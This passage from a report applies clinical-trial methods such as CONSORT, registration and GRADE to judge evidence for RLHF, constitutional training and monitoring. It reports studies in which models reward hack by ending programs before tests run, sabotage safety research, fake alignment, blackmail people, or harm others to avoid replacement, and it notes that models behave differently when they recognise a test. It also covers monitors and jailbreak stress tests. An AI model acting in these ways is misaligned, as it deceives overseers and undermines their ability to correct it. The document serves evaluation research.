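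The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches real attempts as reliably as planted ones. If the model attempts sabotage only when it expects the monitor to miss it, the second step adds nothing and the limit returns to 1 in 100,000. If the model also held back throughout the 300,000 tasks because it recognised them as tests, even that limit is unsupported. Further evidence would have to rule out both possibilities.

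Stress tests can supply some of the evidence that a trial can't. Testers look for the conditions most likely to make a safeguard fail, for example by training a model to evade the monitor. Baines and colleagues did something similar when they changed a few of the later training examples to favour profit, and their model mostly stopped following its charter when it conflicted with profit. One such failure disproves a claim that a technique is robust. If testers find no failures, the result is harder to interpret, because it depends on how skilled they were and how long they tried. The rule of three doesn't apply, since they chose the cases deliberately.

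Evidence about mechanism helps researchers judge whether a result will hold in untested conditions. Glasziou and colleagues say a plausible mechanism strengthens a claim, and all three of their worked examples have one. Plausibility is not enough, since doctors also had a plausible mechanism for the heart drugs in CAST. A supposed mechanism is more convincing when researchers intervene on it and the behaviour changes as predicted. OpenAI did this by editing its models' reasoning, and found that the safeguard might fail when a model believes nobody is testing it.

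The best-supported claims in a safety case are often about the system around the model. Engineers can check directly whether an agent's account can move money or copy files to another network, and the answer doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Limits on access can therefore reduce the damage from a catastrophic failure even when nobody can estimate how likely the model is to cause one.

The developer should also state in its safety case what evidence would overturn it. If the true rate of attempted sabotage were 1 in 100,000 tasks, the chance of an attempt in the first 1,000 tasks after release would be about 1%. A confirmed attempt that early would be strong evidence that the limit was wrong. The developer should decide before release what it would switch off if that happened.

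## Registering, reporting and independently checking a trial

Outsiders can judge a trial only if its researchers disclose what they planned, what they did and what they found. Medicine has standard checklists for this. SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) covers the protocol, the detailed plan researchers write before a trial starts. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers the report they publish afterwards.

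### What the 2025 checklists ask for

One group updated both checklists in 2025, after a survey of 317 people and a meeting of 30 experts. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items. Researchers should give the trial's registration number and date, and say where to find the protocol, the analysis plan and the data. They should report how they looked for harms, what each arm actually received, how they handled missing data, and any outcome or analysis they added after the trial began. A flow diagram shows how many participants they assigned, lost and analysed.

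The 34 protocol items in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) overlap heavily with these. Some matter most before the trial starts. Researchers should justify their choice of comparator, state what authority the sponsor has over the analysis and the report, and say who will see interim results and who can stop the trial.

Neither checklist measures a trial's quality. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT as a quality score, and CONSORT gives no advice on design. A developer could truthfully report that it trained one model per arm, picked the best checkpoint only for its own technique, and used a judge from the same model family. This would be a complete report of a poor trial, but readers could see the trial's flaws, which they can't do when researchers leave these facts out.

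Checklists seem to improve reporting. In a review covering 16,604 trials, 25 of 27 CONSORT items were reported more completely in journals that endorse CONSORT than in journals that don't. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove endorsement caused the difference, since endorsing journals may attract more careful researchers.

### The 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extended CONSORT to health treatments and tests that rely on AI, such as software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy. The extension, CONSORT-AI, has 14 items.

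| Group | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Version (2 items) | The type of model, in the title or abstract; the exact version, and whether it changed during the trial |
| Intended use (3) | The purpose, in the title or abstract; the AI's role in patients' care and its intended users; how staff fitted it into each site |
| Participants and inputs (4) | Which people were eligible; which data were eligible; how researchers obtained and selected the data; what they did about poor or missing data |
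| Human-AI interaction (3) | Who handled the inputs and with what expertise; what the AI produced; how its output affected decisions |
| Error analysis (1) | The AI's mistakes and how researchers found them, or why they didn't look |
| Access (1) | Whether and how others can obtain the AI or its code |

A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, has 15 items for trial protocols. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out these items, which cover largely the same information, plus any existing evidence for the AI.

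Both groups had few examples to learn from. A 2019 search found 316 registered trials of medical AI, of which only seven had published results. Most medical AI at the time detected or diagnosed disease. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out systems that keep learning during use.

### How well published trials comply

Two reviews checked published trials against CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials of medical AI in general. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports, all but one about language models.

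| Item | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | 100% | 95% |
| How staff fitted it into the setting | 98% | 28% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4% |
| Handling of poor or missing inputs | 63% | 0% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Version | 20% | 23% |

Much of the difference comes from scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply, while Ko and colleagues counted an item as met only if researchers had addressed every part of it. When Ko and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the figure for how researchers obtained and selected inputs rose from 12% to 46%. The figure for handling poor inputs stayed at about 5%, so the scoring method doesn't explain that gap. Version and access scored badly under both methods. The median trial in the earlier review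 met 90% of all CONSORT and CONSORT-AI items, but four in five trials did not properly identify the AI they had tested.

The nine of the 74 reports that cited CONSORT-AI fully met 64% of applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. The difference may exist only because careful researchers are more likely to cite a guideline. Martindale and colleagues found that only 3 of 52 journals required or recommended CONSORT-AI.

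Language models can now do this checking at scale, but the result depends on the model. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used one model to score 21,041 trials and found that compliance with CONSORT rose from 27% before 1990 to 57% after 2010. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three models scored the same 20 trials, with average scores of 81% for ChatGPT-4o, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rise over time in the first study is therefore more trustworthy than the 27% or 57% figure. Any alignment trial that used a language model as a judge without naming it would have the same problem.

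### Adapting CONSORT-AI to alignment techniques

CONSORT-AI is for trials in which an AI system is the treatment and patients' health is the outcome. In a trial of an alignment technique, the treatment is a change to the AI or its surroundings. Both arms usually contain an AI, so researchers would have to answer most of the CONSORT-AI items separately for each arm.

The items on intended use and users, participant eligibility, and access carry over with little change. The access item needs an end date, because a company may retire both models soon after the trial. Error analysis also carries over, but because misbehaviour is already the main outcome, this item would cover the judge's mistakes and kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had planned to count.

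The items on version, inputs and human-AI interaction need rewriting. "GPT-4" covers several models that behave differently, and even an exact version number doesn't identify what users received. Ko and colleagues point out that CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt or for settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Only 27% of the reports gave the system prompt. They cite a simulation that submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times at each of five temperatures. When the model had findings from a physical examination, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the accuracy of its leading diagnosis from 100% to 89.4%. Running the arms of an alignment trial at different temperatures could by itself change how often the models misbehaved.

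The items on inputs suit data that researchers can inspect before the AI processes them, such as scans, but chatbot users write their inputs during the trial. Researchers should instead report which conversations they counted and whether any filter changed or blocked messages. For human-AI interaction, they should report what happened after a worrying reply, such as a switch to another model or a message offering a helpline.

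Five things that can decide the result of an alignment trial have no item of their own:

- *Training runs*: how many models researchers trained per arm, including failed runs
- *Tuning effort*: how many settings they tried in each arm, and how much compute they spent
- *Checkpoint selection*: the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and when they fixed it
- *Judge identity*: the judge's model, version and instructions, and its agreement with people in each arm
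- *Evaluation awareness*: how often each arm's model recognised a test, and how researchers measured this

A strict editor could already demand most of these, since under CONSORT trial reports should include enough detail to replicate the intervention. A specific item is harder to overlook, but most trials omit the version even though it has its own item. New items will therefore achieve little unless somebody checks the answers.

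### A checklist for the running example

The table fills in the main items for the trial of constitutional training. Entries without a source in earlier sections are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration | Public registry, before the developer assigns the first user |
| Claim | Affirmed delusions fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000 conversations over 12 weeks |
| Arms | Usual post-training, with or without constitutional training; full list of training data for both |
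| Training runs | One per arm, so the claim covers only these two models |
| Tuning effort | 20 settings tried in each arm |
| Checkpoint | The last one in both arms, by a rule fixed before training |
| Size | 854,000 conversations per arm, from about 85,400 users |
| System | Same system prompt, temperature and filters in both arms; dated log of any change |
| Judge | Named model from a third company; blinded clinicians confirm every flag and check a sample of unflagged conversations |
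| Evaluation awareness | Share of turns in each arm that mention testing or oversight |
| Other harms | Refusals to continue, users leaving after a challenge, hospital admissions among consenting users |
| Publication | Full results within six months of the last conversation, whatever they show |
| Access | Outside researchers can query both models for a year |

Registration before a trial is hard to enforce because a developer could run both models on live traffic for a week and register the trial only if the early figures looked good. A drug company can't secretly test a treatment on a million patients in this way. An outside body could prevent this by generating the random assignments itself after registration. The developer could also publish a hash of each model, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files do. Anyone with authorised access could then confirm that users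 received the registered models, without the developer having to publish them.

### Sponsors and unpublished trials

The developer in the running example is also the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, and it profits if the technique works. It could bias the trial without fraud by comparing its technique with an untreated model instead of the best existing method, or by measuring five unrelated outcomes and emphasising whichever looked best. For a useless technique, the chance that at least one outcome would be statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

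Selective publication does more damage because readers never see the missing trials. Suppose a technique has no effect, and the expected number of affirmed delusions is 47 in each arm of a trial. For the result to favour the technique significantly, the count in the treated arm would have to be about a third lower by chance, which happens in roughly one trial in 40. If only those trials were published, the technique would appear to cut affirmed delusions by about a third or more in every one.

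Registration helps because anyone can compare the registry with the published results, as investigators did for the 74 antidepressant trials described earlier. It works only if developers register every trial, including the ones they expect to fail. Researchers who follow CONSORT and SPIRIT also disclose the sponsor's role, but a sponsor can control the analysis and still comply with both checklists if that control is disclosed.

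### A stricter threshold for significance

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for trials of access to AI. Many would suit alignment trials unchanged. For example, researchers should name one primary outcome in advance, report every harm by arm whether or not it is significant, and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

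The most distinctive guideline sets the threshold for new causal claims at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The case for it is strongest when most of the techniques being tested don't work. Suppose developers test 1,000 techniques, of which 100 work, and every trial has 80% power at either threshold. They detect 80 of the working techniques. At 0.05 they also get 45 false positives, so 36% of their significant results are wrong. At 0.005 they get about 4.5 false positives, and the share falls to about 5%.

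This requires larger trials. The running example's basic figure of 471,000 conversations per arm would rise to about 799,000. A comparison of separately trained models would need at least six models per arm, instead of four, for an exact test to be able to give a p-value below 0.005.

The guideline allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The second exception suits common outcomes better than rare ones. If 1,000 users each had ten conversations with the older model, there would be about one affirmed delusion in total, so for rare harms an exception should depend on the number of events. The stricter threshold makes sense for claims of benefit but not for warnings. If hospital admissions rose in the constitutional arm with a p-value of 0.02, the developer should investigate.

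*Principles and Guidelines* also ranks studies by how far others have checked them. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share their data and code, and at the third, an independent party confirms that the code produces the reported results. The top level requires others to reanalyse the data or repeat the study. In a large project in the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. A reanalysis of an alignment trial might likewise confirm that a technique helps but produce a different estimate of how much.

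### STREAM and a code for alignment research

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting tests of models themselves, initially tests of whether they could help someone create chemical or biological weapons. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, STREAM has criteria in six areas and explicitly excludes randomised trials of access to AI. It could improve reports of the benchmark tests that precede an alignment trial, but a developer would still need CONSORT to report the trial.

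In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a broader code with eight principles, including advance registration, full reporting of failures and independent verification. Its requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Exploratory work needs little more than honest labelling, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures needs an independent replication or a hostile test by outsiders. Journals or funders would use a lottery to choose some of the most important claims for verification, so that a laboratory couldn't steer checkers towards the results most likely to hold up.

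Navaie coded ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, to find out how far current research falls short. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field.

The pilot is too weak to establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could cite such a check. The interval is valid only if the sample was random and the coding accurate. The only coder was Navaie, who had also designed the code that the pilot supports. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

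The measure also doesn't count later checks, because papers usually appear before anyone outside has tried to replicate them. Tice and colleagues, for example, could hardly have cited OpenAI's later experiment with their training documents. A better measure would count the independent tests of each paper's main claim over several years after publication.

In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers, including the original work on constitutional training, from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met) on each principle. Navaie describes the verification scores as near zero in every group of papers, but the paper's table gives averages of 0 for red-teaming, 0.75 for RLHF and 1 for the other two groups, which suggests partial compliance in those three. Every paper scored 0 for full reporting and for a structured account of uncertainty. A second coder scored three of the papers and mostly agreed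 (κ = 0.79), which shows that two people can apply the scale consistently but is little evidence about the field.

Companies may object that such openness would expose trade secrets or help people misuse their models. Navaie answers that drug companies publish protocols and side effects without publishing how to make the drug. Under the code, a company could withhold dangerous or confidential material, but it would have to log what it withheld and why, name the people who approved the decision, and set a date or condition for reviewing it.

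### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, two leading developers gave outsiders more access than a published paper provides. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

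OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The nearest equivalent in a drug trial is a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who examine the results during the trial. Under SPIRIT, researchers should state whether the committee is independent of the sponsor and the funder, and who makes the final decision to stop the trial. The committee oversees one trial under one protocol, while evaluators inside a company can look more widely and may find problems that no protocol anticipated. But access to staff and documents doesn't by itself give anyone outside the company control over random assignment, the analysis or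 the decision to stop.

Embedded evaluators could take on that role in the running example. They would hold the key that links users to arms, check the log of changes to both models, and run the registered analysis before the developer saw the results. They would also need the authority to pause the trial if one arm did clearly worse.

Redaction rights matter most when the evidence is sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concerned the pace of research, not an alignment technique, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redactions may have been reasonable, but readers had to take much of the conclusion on trust. A trial's contract could let the company redact details of its training methods but forbid it to redact the number of users in each arm,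 the results on registered outcomes or the departures from the plan.

Reporting delays also need a limit. By the Center for Global Development's count, a model generation lasts under four months. If a company could hold back a report for that long, users might not learn that a model had affirmed delusions until a newer model had replaced it.

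## Grading the present evidence for RLHF, constitutional training and monitoring

Under GRADE, the evidence for each technique needs separate ratings for test scores, behaviour in use and harm to people. When researchers train two copies of the same base model, one with the technique and one without, nothing about a copy can influence which treatment it gets. Evidence from such comparisons can reasonably start at high, like evidence from randomised trials, even without random assignment. Comparisons between different companies' models, or between successive releases, start at low because the models differ in many other ways.

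Whether reviewers should downgrade evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. If researchers trained one model per arm, reviewers should downgrade for imprecision, because the result may be specific to those runs. Artificial prompts make the evidence indirect for claims about real use, but not for claims only about test scores. A model recognising a test also makes the evidence indirect for claims about real use, but claims about its score are unaffected because the score did change.

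A developer that tested its own technique also chose the comparator, the test and what to publish. Under GRADE, reviewers can lower a rating for risk of bias or publication bias because of those choices, but not simply because the developer ran the test. They should not count the same fault under both headings.

### What raters preferred in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' answers. Raters then compared models on prompts from OpenAI customers whose data was not used in training. The table gives the results for the largest models; 50% would mean no preference.

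| Comparator | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after training on sample answers only | 73% |

The last comparison is the fairest test of RLHF itself, because both models had learned from sample answers. Most raters had also supplied the rankings used to train InstructGPT, so the endpoint was close to the training signal. However, raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

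The evidence on harm was much weaker. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers to tasks such as summarising a text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but had no advantage without that request. The model trained only on sample answers was the least toxic, although raters liked its answers least. These results therefore give no reason to credit the RLHF stage with reducing toxicity.

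Raters also recorded violent content, harmful advice and similar problems in answers to customers' prompts, but these were too rare to reveal significant differences between models. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

Anthropic tested harmfulness more directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some sought help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The initial dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

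Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than models also trained on the harmlessness comparisons. RLHF can therefore make a model more or less harmful depending on what the raters reward, so a claim about "RLHF" should specify the raters' instructions. The harmlessness training also had an unwanted effect at one stage, when many of the models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

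Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. The study's best-controlled experiment trained two models with the same settings on the same amount of data, and varied only the source of the data. It had one training run per arm and measured only helpfulness.

The claim that raters prefer the answers of RLHF models deserves one downgrade, because the raters' tastes also shaped the training. One is enough because two companies found the same effect, and OpenAI found it at every model size it tested. The claim that RLHF reduces harmful answers in chat deserves a further downgrade because it rests on a small number of training runs.

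### Good behaviour in chat, misaligned agents

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic exposed a larger gap. They studied models that had learned in coding exercises to reward hack, meaning to earn the reward for a task without doing it, for example by ending a program before its tests could run. The models went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made them behave well in chat tests, but they remained misaligned when they worked as agents. More varied RLHF training helped.

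Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude 4, a commercial model. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of its alignment data consisted of chats without tool use. They think this gap is largely why the model sometimes blackmailed people in fictional office scenarios. In a later experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the same harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but it improved slightly faster on the agent scenarios.

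Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model can behave well on standard questions but still give misaligned answers under other prompts. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The rate of misaligned answers to standard questions fell almost to zero, but it was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of computer code.

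That is still a small rate, and the repair used sample answers instead of RLHF. Dubiński and colleagues got a much worse result when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence. With 20% insecure code in the mix, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Each result comes from at least three training runs, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain them.

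Independent groups have begun to repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' work. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AISI, reproduced the experiment with open models, but their low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to judge one proposed remedy, inoculation prompting. This remedy tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as misbehaving. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the misalignment and the benefit of inoculation prompting, with five training runs per condition. Their replication does not cover the failure of chat-based RLHF. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful misalignment, depending on the design of the training environment.

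Because the difference between chat and agent test results has been explained, each set of tests should have its own grade, as with carotid surgery. The grade for agent tests should be lower because results vary with the training data and much of the evidence comes from models that had first learned to misbehave in experiments.

### Sixteen principles and a changed instruction

Constitutional training began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. A model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained a new model on the revisions. An AI then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers. Its choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in otherwise ordinary RLHF, while people still judged helpfulness.

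Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They found the constitutional models significantly more harmless than the RLHF models and only slightly less helpful. The comparisons covered 24 model snapshots, but many were checkpoints from the same training run, so they are not 24 independent tests of the method.

The scoring also favoured the new technique. In Anthropic's earlier work, raters chose the less harmful answer, which often rewarded a flat refusal. For the new comparison, the company told raters to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The RLHF comparator had been trained on data collected under the old rule, so it had often been rewarded for the evasive answers that now counted against it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it lowered the comparator's scores. The new rule may well be better, but a fair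 trial would have required retraining the comparator under it.

All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts, so the arms were also well matched in that respect. But the constitutional models had first been trained on revised answers, while the RLHF models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The study is good evidence that AI feedback can replace many human labels, but weaker evidence that written principles make a model safer than human feedback gathered under the same instructions does.

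### Recent training on principles

Developers now also train models on documents that discuss the principles and on examples of reasoning from them. Kutasov and colleagues tested several versions of this training on Claude models, using scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Anthropic published these scenarios after the models had finished pretraining, so the pretraining data could not have included them.

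| Training | Misaligned actions before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | About 3% |
| Documents about the constitution plus stories about well-behaved AIs (blackmail only) | 65% | 19% |

In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data cut the rate of misaligned actions from 22% to about 1%. The last step in making the dataset was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate fell only to 19%. This comparison works much like a placebo arm, because the questions and format stayed the same. It suggests that most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers, and that extra training on dilemmas achieved little by itself.

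The same study also gives a reason to distrust low scores. Training directly on scenarios that resembled the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve results on a separate automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

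*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence from repeated runs. Li and Wichers worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, but the models came from the Qwen family. Some models were trained first on synthetic documents explaining a set of principles about self-preservation, then on sample conversations that followed those principles. Others were trained only on the conversations, with written reasoning included. The test put each model in charge of a company's email and gave it a chance to avoid being replaced by doing harm.

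| Model | Starting rate of misaligned actions | Conversations with reasoning only | Documents plus conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Each result is an average over four training seeds. The combination of documents and conversations did far better than either alone. But the principles dealt with the same temptation as the test, so the result may not extend to other kinds of misconduct. The advantage also shrank with more data. On Qwen3-32B, a large enough set of conversations with reasoning worked about as well as the combination.

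A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the documents' content. Li and colleagues trained two models on identical statements of preference about cheese, but first trained each on different documents. One set explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. The first model then favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers about politics. Since the cheese examples were identical and both models were trained on documents, the difference must have come from the explanations. This supports the proposed mechanism, but does not show that it would work for behaviour like sabotage.

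Other studies vary in how well they guard against bias. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about whatever principles they were given, tested them on principles and subjects absent from training, and checked its LLM judge against human judgements. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), researchers trained a small model on each of two constitutions and looked for differences by reading the answers to 100 hostile prompts themselves. This comparison can suggest hypotheses, but it can't show that either constitution reduced harm.

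### Studies that found no benefit

Several results conflict with this evidence. OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AIs found no clear benefit on its more realistic tests. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Li and colleagues also found that documents did little without conversations to follow them, so the two results may be compatible. The difference may also have arisen because OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing well in fictional situations and did not explain a set of principles.

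A different result is harder to reconcile. According to Jose and Stastny, Khursheed and colleagues (2026) found no improvement from adding documents to training on constitutional conversations, and models trained on the documents showed more misalignment of the kind that appears only in certain contexts.

Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that training on documents can change what a model says without having the intended effect on what it later learns. They trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. The researchers hoped that this belief would work like inoculation prompting and stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment.

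It did not. After learning to reward hack, the models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. With four runs in one arm and five in the other, there are 126 ways to divide the runs, and the observed division was the most extreme, which gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. These documents contradicted an association the model already had, whereas a constitution mostly reinforces ideas about good conduct that are common in ordinary text. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether constitutional training works, but it is a good reason not to use a model's stated agreement with its principles as an endpoint.

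These disagreements justify separate grades for documents followed by demonstrations and for documents alone. The combination has large effects in repeated runs, but the main studies come from Anthropic or its fellows. Lowet and Kurzeja's placebo-controlled experiment found a smaller gain of about 15 percentage points on one jailbreak test, which supports the general idea. The evidence for documents alone deserves two downgrades, one for inconsistent results and one for studies with only one run per arm.

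### Monitors in tests and in service

Testers can send the same attacks to one model with its monitor on and then off, so any difference must come from the monitor. Anthropic reports that its constitutional classifiers, which filter attempts to misuse a model, stop the great majority of jailbreaks. People spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden request. These results are reasonable evidence that the filter stops known kinds of attack, but like other stress tests, they don't give a failure rate for future attacks.

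Monitors that read a model's internal activity are less mature. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating this activity into text had become a basis for monitors the company already uses in production, but that they were not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence. The statement is credible because a company has little reason to understate its own safeguards, but it is expert opinion rather than a measurement.

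An unreliable monitor can still be a useful backup. Suppose a filter misses 10 of every 100 attacks and a second monitor catches half of all attacks. If the two fail independently, 5 attacks get through instead of 10, but if the second monitor misses every attack the filter misses, all 10 still get through. Developers can't tell which is the case from separate accuracy figures, so they need to measure how often both miss the same attack.

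There is little evidence about monitors in real use. The published results for OpenAI's safety summaries and Anthropic's self-harm classifier don't show whether people at risk were better off. The reductions that OpenAI announced in October 2025 came from a model update, so they can't be credited to a monitor. The closest controlled evidence is the observational study of Facebook comments, but it covered people writing to each other in public. A user asking a chatbot for instructions in private may respond differently to a block.

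### Do large, repeated effects deserve an upgrade?

A developer could object that these grades are too harsh. GRADE allows a higher rating for large effects, and misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training at OpenAI on realistic scenarios improved scores on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in subjects the training had not covered.

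The objection is correct as far as chance is concerned. Suppose runs of the same procedure differ with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the figure from the study of reasoning in Greek. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 6.2 points, and a fall of 63 points is about ten times that. Reviewers need not downgrade such a result for imprecision even if each arm has only one run, as with the largest effect that Tice and colleagues found.

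It also succeeds for filters that stop known attacks, where tests on an identical model leave no plausible confounder.

Large gaps between companies' models don't show that an alignment technique caused them. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of ten leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a misalignment rate near zero, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 33.1% and Grok 4.20 averaged 36.3%. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is the company best known for constitutional training, but the models also differ in their pretraining, size, data and other choices their makers made. Training on scenarios that resemble a test can also produce a near-zero score without making a model behave well elsewhere, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

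A large effect on a test doesn't make the test more relevant to real use. OpenAI's training against scheming had a much larger effect in artificial scenarios than in conversations closer to real ones. More studies don't help if they all use similar scenarios, because they share the same weakness. The size of an effect also depends on what it is compared with. On Qwen3-32B, training on documents plus conversations cut misaligned actions almost eightfold from the starting rate, but only by half compared with training on conversations that included reasoning.

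### The grades

The grades below are this report's judgement, and another reviewer could reasonably move several of them by one level. A technique is "not graded" if there appear to be no studies comparing people's outcomes with and without it. Trials of warmer or more sycophantic chatbots don't fill this gap, because they varied a model's behaviour rather than its alignment training.

| Technique and claim | Start | Reasons for downgrading | Grade |
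|---|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | | | |
| Test scores: raters prefer the answers | High | −1: the raters' preferences also shaped the training | Moderate |
| Test scores: fewer harmful answers in chat | High | −1: developers set the raters' standards; −1: few training runs | Low |
| Test scores: fewer misaligned actions by agents | High | −1: developers ran the main studies; −1: results vary with the training data; −1: many of the models had first learned to misbehave in experiments | Very low |
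| Behaviour in use: fewer harmful answers | High | −1: developer's own raters; −1: too few harmful answers to compare; −1: old models, judged on collected prompts and not in live use | Very low |
| Harm to people | – | No comparative studies | Not graded |
| **Constitutional training** | | | |
| Test scores: documents plus demonstrations, in agent scenarios | High | −1: Anthropic or its fellows ran the main studies, on scenarios close to the training goals | Moderate |
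| Test scores: documents alone | High | −1: inconsistent results; −1: one run per arm in important studies | Low |
| Behaviour in use: less deception by agents doing real work | High | −2: artificial scenarios that models may recognise; −1: developers chose the tests | Very low |
| Harm to people | – | No comparative studies | Not graded |
| **Monitoring** | | | |
| Test scores: filters stop known kinds of attack | High | −1: the developer ran and reported the tests | Moderate |
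| Behaviour in use: fewer harmful exchanges completed | Low | −1: the best evidence concerns Facebook comments, not AI models | Very low |
| Harm to people | – | No comparative studies | Not graded |
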